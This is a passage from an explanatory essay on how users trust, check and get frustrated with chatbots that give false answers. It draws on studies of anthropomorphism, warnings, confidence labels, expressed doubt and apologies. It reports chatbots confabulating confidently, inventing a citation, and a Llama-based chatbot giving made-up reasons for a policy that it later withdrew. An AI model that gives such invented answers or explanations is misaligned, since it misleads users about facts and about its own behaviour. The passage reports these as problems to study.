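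The machine video also did not protect people from the false answers that frustrate users most. A well-written confabulation, such as Claude's 27%, seldom contradicts itself. People who watched the machine video accepted consistent responses about as often as everyone else, although half of those responses were false.

Neither experiment tested Mollick's advice exactly. A companion is not a fallible coworker, and watching a video about what LLMs are differs from deciding to treat one in a certain way. Mollick and Willison both deny that LLMs are people. Many survey respondents say that ChatGPT is conscious, and *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes those who may really believe it from those who may only be willing to say so. The paper links the risk of trusting a chatbot too much to real belief, so a user who merely talks to a chatbot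 like a colleague may be less likely to trust it too much.

### Does crediting a model with a mind raise trust?

It depends on which mental traits people attribute to the model. In the preregistered study *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested how trust relates to beliefs about a model's experience, which includes emotions and consciousness, and its intelligence, which includes reasoning and planning. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, people's beliefs about a model's mental states predicted their trust in its advice differently from their judgements of its intelligence.

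That fits the companion video, which raised belief in both emotional and cognitive capacities without raising trust. It also makes "treat it like a person" ambiguous advice, because a user who takes it to mean that the chatbot has feelings may trust it differently from one who takes it to mean that the chatbot can think.

People infer one human quality from another, so the two are hard to separate in practice. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied how warm and how competent a language model was. A moderately competent model seemed warmer (by about 1.1 points) and more empathetic than a minimally competent one, as well as more competent.

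When people choose their own human comparisons for AI, they rarely compare it to a fallible person. In *From tools to thieves*, the vast majority of the public's metaphors for AI implied both warmth and competence. One person compared it to a "fairy god mother", who is "all knowing and there to help you out". Someone who pictures AI this way already treats it like a person, and an invented reference is likely to disappoint them badly.

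Warmer metaphors for AI also go with greater deference to it. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied people using an LLM as an oracle on subjective personal questions. Participants gave a metaphor for AI before the conversation. Each additional standard deviation of warmth in the metaphor was associated with 55% higher odds of using the model this way at least once. If 30% of people with a metaphor of average warmth did so (a hypothetical figure), about 40% of those with a metaphor one standard deviation warmer would. This is a correlation, and people who like AI may both describe it more warmly and ask it more questions. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a friendlier picture of AI makes people more sceptical.

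### Anger at humanlike service chatbots

Customer service offers the most direct evidence on whether a human manner calms people who are already upset. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) begins with 461,689 chats between a telephone company's customers and its chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon face and a list of likes and dislikes. Customers rated about 34,600 of the chats. Customers whose messages contained angry words were less satisfied if they addressed the chatbot by name, but using the name made no difference among customers who showed no anger.

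People who use a chatbot's name may differ from other customers in many ways, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought arrived broken. Some read a version designed to make them angry, in which customer service had already put them on hold and passed them around. All participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and wrote in the first person. Both followed the same steps and left the problem unresolved. Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of 5 and the automated centre 2.58. Participants who had read the neutral version rated the two about equally.

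The effect seems to be specific to anger. In a parallel study with a sad story, people were more satisfied with the humanlike chatbot (2.53 versus 1.90). The effect also depends on the outcome. In another experiment, angry participants thought no worse of the company for using Jamie when the chatbot solved their problem.

Crolic and colleagues' explanation is that a name and a face led people to expect a more effective chatbot, and that angry people punished the company when the chatbot fell short. Their last experiment varied human likeness and expected competence separately. All 302 participants read an angry story. Half then read a warning that the chatbot would do its best but was "just a bot", and that they should not get their hopes too high.

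The table shows how effective participants expected the chatbot to be and how they rated the company afterwards, both from 1 to 7.

| | Automated centre | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, no warning | 4.53 | 5.34 |
| Expected effectiveness, with warning | 3.83 | 3.73 |
| Rating of the company, no warning | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Rating of the company, with warning | 4.25 | 4.32 |

Jamie raised expectations and lowered the company's rating, but both differences disappeared when a warning reminded people that they were dealing with a bot. This supports the part of Mollick's advice that asks users to expect less, but it counts against the idea that a personality lowers expectations by itself. Jamie was a polished assistant, though, not a stressed-out intern called Sydney, so the sort of person users imagine may matter more than whether they imagine a person at all.

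Averaged over both chatbots, people rated the company about the same with the warning as without it. The plain automated centre with no warning got the highest rating in the table, though its lead over the two groups that read the warning may be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues found a clear benefit from low expectations, perhaps because their human typists did the job well and could exceed those expectations. Crolic and colleagues' chatbot left the customer's problem unresolved, so even people with low expectations had little reason to be pleased.

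In Bellger and colleagues' experiment, people were less angry at an AI's error when the AI was humanlike, which seems to conflict with Crolic and colleagues' finding. But the error itself caused their anger, whereas Crolic's participants were angry before the chat began. A human manner might reduce anger at a first mistake but irritate somebody who has already been through several. A chatbot user who has corrected the same error three times is closer to the second case.

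Thinking of a chatbot as a person may also affect anger and frustration differently. Crolic and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that people feel anger when they hold somebody else responsible for a bad outcome and frustration when they hold the situation responsible. A failing machine is more like a situation than somebody to blame, so thinking of it as a person might turn frustration into anger instead of reducing it. The researchers did not test this, and they averaged the two feelings when they checked whether their stories made people angry.

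### Patience and checking

These experiments offer stronger support for expecting less of a chatbot than for seeing it as human. The researchers measured how usable people found a system, how willing they were to use it, and what they thought of a company. None tested whether people who discover that a chatbot's confident answer is false are less frustrated if they had pictured it as a fallible colleague rather than a machine.

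Mollick's and Willison's own experience is some evidence that treating the model as a fallible person helps, but both recommend patience in settings where people find mistakes quickly. It is easier to be relaxed about a colleague's errors when each one wastes only a few minutes. Willison insists on testing all code that an LLM writes, and an invented library causes an error as soon as the program tries to load it. Mollick advises people to start with tasks in their own field, where they can quickly see what the AI gets wrong.

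Someone who asks about an unfamiliar paper does not have this protection, and being patient with a chatbot may help less than being patient with a person. A colleague who hears that a figure looks wrong can check the paper, but a chatbot without access to it may just guess again. Asking the chatbot to do better, as Mollick suggests, could produce a more convincing false answer.

Frustration can also be useful. Illingworth now checks every number a chatbot supplies, and many of the students Viana and colleagues interviewed gave up LLMs for some tasks. A user who had shrugged off the same errors as ordinary human failings might have been happier, but would have had less reason to change their habits. Whether calmer users check less is unknown, because the studies that measured people's feelings about a chatbot did not record whether they checked its answers. If complaints drop after a company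 gives its chatbot an endearing, error-prone character, users may have learned what to expect, or they may have stopped looking for mistakes.

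## What helps users match their trust to a chatbot's accuracy?

Staying calm about false answers doesn't help users if they also believe more of them. They need trust calibration, a match between how much they trust a chatbot and how often it is right. This takes more than caution, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. A user accepts 76 of the right answers (95%) and 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70%). The company then adds a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Of the next 100 answers, 80 are again right, and the user accepts 64 of those (80%) and 11 of the wrong ones (55%). Acceptance has fallen by 15 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the user is warier but no better at telling which answers are wrong.

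The warning led the user to reject three more false answers, but also twelve more true ones. Of the answers the user accepted, about 16% were false before the warning and about 15% after it. The user's trust fits better in one sense, because accepting 75 answers is closer to the chatbot's 80 right ones than accepting 90 was. But a user who accepted 80 answers at random would match the chatbot's accuracy exactly and still believe about 16 false ones. A well-calibrated user would accept nearly all of the 80 right answers and few of the 20 wrong ones.

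### Lessons and general warnings

None of the videos that Chen and colleagues tested, which were a kind of short lesson, clearly changed how often people agreed with an AI system. Users could act on a lesson about where LLMs tend to guess, such as the findings of obscure papers, so it might help more than a lesson about how LLMs work.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a general warning and two other measures. They gave about 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the law school admission test. They also showed them two sets of photographs of jars and asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans each jar held. Participants answered, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The advice was bad as often as it was good.

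One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the answer.

The table shows how often people followed advice that was better than their own answer and advice that was worse. For the jars, "followed" means they moved their answer more than halfway towards the advice.

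| | Good advice, law questions | Bad advice, law questions | Good advice, jars | Bad advice, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the law questions, people who saw the reminder followed bad advice less often without following good advice any less. The researchers divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That is fairly weak evidence from an experiment with several measures and two tasks, and the groups' final scores did not clearly differ. The ratio can also overstate improvement. In the invented example, it rises from 1.36 to 1.45 although the user gains almost nothing.

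With the jars, the reminder seems to have worked more like the warning in the invented example. People followed both good and bad advice a little less, but either change could have been due to chance.

The reminder was the same on every answer, so it did not indicate which advice was bad. It presumably helped by prompting people to reread the argument. Rereading a logic question may reveal the flaw in a bad answer, but people can't check an estimate of the chickpeas in a jar by counting them, because some are hidden from view.

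On the law questions, highlighting made people rely less on bad advice, but they may also have followed good advice less. Leaving out the answer made people take much longer. Bo and colleagues did not measure frustration, but they asked people how confident they were in their answers. On the law questions, confidence rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly whether to follow it. Among people who followed the advice, only those who saw the reminder gained clearly less confidence from bad advice than from good advice.

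A reminder may also wear off. Bo and colleagues mention "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears all the time. They suspect that disclaimers work best on new or occasional users, but their participants saw only four answers each.

### Labels, percentages and sources

A label on each answer could in principle show users which answers are most likely to be wrong, which a general warning cannot do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such labels in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews with eight chatbot users, a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI, and an experiment with 5,151 participants.

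The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was in its answer, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed a very confident system had already checked the answer, and said "I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

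Someone who reads "85% confident" as the chance that an answer is right should expect about 15 false answers in every 100 with that label, but someone who takes it to mean the system has already checked its work may expect none.

In the survey, about 95% of respondents said they verified a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, but only 1.4% said they always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. These figures are self-reported, and people may well check less than they say.

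Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, the wrong answer about snake plants advised watering them every day and standing them in direct sunlight. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw one of three displays of high or low confidence, source icons, or source icons with a sentence on how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

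At first, people trusted the chatbot slightly more if it described its confidence in words or showed source icons than if it gave a percentage. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but a figure of 85% also draws attention to the 15% chance that the answer is wrong.

People who saw any sign of confidence rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a couple of words under the answer affected ratings as much as whether the answer was correct.

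The researchers gave high and low confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels could not have helped anyone tell which answers were right. The participants also judged a screenshot, so they could not open a source or ask a second question. The experiment shows that people take some notice of confidence labels, which would be useful if the labels were accurate but harmful otherwise.

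Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of display no longer affected their trust or their overall impression of the chatbot. Among those who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by about half a point on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. Overall impression, the closest thing in this experiment to a measure of frustration, fell by 1.8 points after a wrong answer.

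A label might still affect how people feel about a mistake. One interviewee said that a low-confidence label would at least have prepared them for it. Another, imagining a wrong answer marked as highly confident, said "I'll be very mad." In the experiment, trust fell only 0.15 of a point further on average after a mistake labeled high-confidence than after one labeled low-confidence. The high-confidence label may simply have raised trust by about that much before the mistake.

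Unlike a percentage, a source gives people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a study in which people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT. Explanations, sources and inconsistencies seemed to influence whether they believed it. In one answer, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that both had hosted them twice. People who noticed contradictions like this often asked follow-up questions.

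*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that, in an experiment with 308 people, explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

Users can look for inconsistencies by asking a question again in a new conversation. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and anyone who saw all three would know not to trust any of them. This method does not catch an error that the model repeats every time.

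Sources help less when users don't open them. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted to skipping the check when in a rush, and in Liao and Sundar's study of health advice, trust in false information fell only among people who clicked a button to verify it. Opening them doesn't always help either, since another of Warren and colleagues' interviewees had followed links to websites that did not exist.

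### When the model says it isn't sure

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, as an unsure colleague would. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 Americans, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and they could also search the internet. The AI got four of the eight questions right.

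In one group the AI never expressed doubt. In two others it sometimes did, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" for one group and "It's not clear, but…" for the other. A fourth group had no AI. The table shows how often people's final answers were right. (The researchers estimated each column separately, so the last is not an exact average of the other two.)

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
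|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but…" | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | 90% | 48% | 73% |

The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. People agreed with its wrong answers 67% of the time when it expressed no doubt and 52% of the time when it sometimes wrote "I'm not sure". Their agreement with its right answers did not fall.

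At these rates, the user in the invented example would accept about three fewer false answers and no fewer true ones. The general warning also led the user to accept three fewer false answers, but twelve fewer true ones. The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, and people might check less readily if it were usually right. Also, the researchers had not planned in advance to analyze right and wrong answers separately, though they had planned the test that found higher accuracy overall.

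The result is surprising because the researchers varied the doubt at random, so it gave no hint of which answers were wrong. The doubt seems to have worked by making people check. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported using an internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. They reported relying on the AI's answer for 57% of the doubtful answers and 73% of the others. If a chatbot expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong, users could check the answers that most needed it.

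People were less keen to use the AI when it wrote "I'm not sure" (an average of 2.91 out of 5) than when it expressed no doubt (3.25). One participant found it too "non-committal" to trust, but on average participants rated its trustworthiness about the same. "It's not clear" did not reduce people's wish to use the AI, but its effect on accuracy was smaller and could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues did not measure frustration, either during the task or after people learned that an answer was false.

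A developer may therefore have to choose between a chatbot that people want to use and one that makes them more accurate. Expressing doubt reduced the harm from the AI's wrong answers but did not remove it. The group without any AI still did best, mainly because the AI was wrong so often.

Some ways of showing doubt can discourage users from checking an answer. An LLM's answer usually contains several claims, some less reliable than others, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) examined the effect of showing uncertainty at different levels within an answer. When the cues applied to individual relations stated in the answer, people searched the internet and checked links less, and relied more on the LLM and its cues. This would save users time if the cues were accurate, but users would be more likely to miss a false claim stated confidently. "I'm not sure" gives users less detail, which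 may be why it makes them look elsewhere.

Declining to answer is the strongest way to express doubt. Nahar and colleagues, who found that people were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal, also tested whether refusals affected trust in the answers an AI did give. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes declined as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. They were right, because half of the answers each system gave were false.

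A real model that usually declines to answer instead of guessing, such as Gemini 4 Argon, may warrant that extra trust. Nahar and colleagues' result suggests that users may not notice on their own that a model does this, at least over 18 questions, but a company could tell them.

Some people dislike refusals more than others. Nahar and colleagues measured "need for cognitive closure", a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People who scored high on it rated systems that refused 0.41 points lower, out of 5, than one that never did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers only 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people who scored low. The users who most want a chatbot to answer every question may therefore be the most easily misled by its guesses.

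### Explaining an error

*Who's Sorry Now* compared three ways for a chatbot to apologise for a mistake. Participants watched conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot cited a nonexistent paper on mindfulness. When Alice pointed this out, it apologised and recommended a real paper. Participants saw two versions of the apology at a time and chose the one they preferred.

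The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The empathic one acknowledged that false citations could waste a researcher's time. The explanatory one said that the chatbot makes mistakes because it generates answers from patterns in its training data and does not verify them. Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology, and this preference was clear when the chatbot had got the time of a restaurant booking wrong. When the chatbot had invented a paper, the explanatory apology came first, but none of the differences between the three apologies was large enough to rule out chance.

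Perhaps no apology addresses what bothers people about an invented source. The explanation in this scene was true, but it applied equally to the chatbot's next citation, which Alice accepted. A user who took it seriously would have opened the second paper too. In the booking scene, the chatbot explained that it had overlooked a time zone difference. That accounted for the specific mistake and gave some reason to think the correction was right. Some participants rejected explanations as excuses.

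The study also asked people whether they would be angry about each kind of mistake and would not use the chatbot again. For the invented paper, their agreement averaged 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little below the midpoint. This was not clearly different from their reaction to the wrong booking time or to a sexist career suggestion. But they were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented paper than after the wrong time. One participant wrote, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake," but would probably not use it again.

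These ratings are about the mistakes, so they do not show whether any of the apologies would have made people less angry or more trusting. A preference for one apology over another is also weak evidence that the preferred one would change what people do.

In a TU Dortmund experiment by Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche, more people kept using a failed AI system after an explanation than after a humanlike attempt to repair trust. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, the humanlike systems apologised or asked a follow-up question, while the others explained which factors had produced the result or offered alternatives.

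Continued use is good for the company, but it does not by itself mean that users' trust matches the system's accuracy more closely. If the system makes as many errors as before, a user who returns after a good explanation may believe more of them. An explanation helps users judge how far to trust the system when it lets them predict where the system will fail next.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations from a virtual human partner and a robot partner in a computer-simulated military mission. The partner led the way and warned of danger, but at one point the participant ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity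 (whether it kept to acceptable principles) as aspects of its trustworthiness.

When the partner explained that it had made an error, its ratings recovered on all three, but when it explained that it had made a choice, only its ability rating recovered. The researchers found no differences between the human and the robot, although earlier research had led them to expect some. This agrees with Rieger and colleagues' findings about advisers and counts against the idea that people are generally slower to forgive a machine.

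Users may see a chatbot's confabulation as an error if they believe the model tried and failed to find the answer. If they learn that the company rewarded the model for guessing, they may instead see the confabulation as the result of the company's choice and find it harder to forgive. This is a conjecture, because Kox and colleagues did not study chatbots. If it is right, an honest explanation of why chatbots guess could improve users' judgement while making them think worse of the company.

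### Is a chatbot's apology bullshit?

Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology is longer than a recorded message apologising to callers on hold, but hardly better. They draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the most serious kind of apology, which has twelve typical features, including getting the facts right, accepting responsibility, feeling sorrow or guilt, and committing oneself not to do it again. The recorded message has about two of the twelve. When a user complained of losing $130 because of a wrong answer, Microsoft's Copilot replied that it understood how frustrating this could be, but there was no feeling behind the words.

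Smith's list describes an ideal that many human apologies fall short of, so Magnus and colleagues add two arguments that chatbots cannot apologise at all. The first is that an apology is an act as well as a statement. An umpire's call counts only because the umpire makes it, and an apology likewise has to come from somebody who can take a certain attitude to their own conduct. A chatbot writes "I" because it learned from text by people who did. The second is that accepting an apology presupposes that the offender is accountable and can make a believable commitment to do better.

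Users can treat a chatbot's statements as testimony while only pretending that it means them, much as people use "Orion's belt" to find stars without believing in a hunter in the sky. Magnus and colleagues accept this pretence for factual statements because it helps users learn about the world. They reject it for apologies because pretending that a chatbot is sorry teaches users only imaginary facts about the chatbot.

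This argument about what an apology is does not predict how people will respond to one. A user may feel better after a kind message from a machine. But the argument helps explain why such an apology is a poor guide to trust. If a chatbot apologises whenever a user complains, the apology is not even good evidence that the original answer was wrong.

The reasons a chatbot gives for its behaviour can be equally unreliable. A user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model why it could not provide links to its sources, and it answered that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected, it apologised again, withdrew both reasons and said that its training data contained no web addresses. It added that it had no insight into the policy. The new explanation may have been true, but the user had no more reason to believe it than the earlier ones.

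Magnus and colleagues allow that chatbots' apologies could become informative if chatbots apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologise for correct answers. Users could then judge from the apology, or its absence, whether an answer was wrong and how badly.
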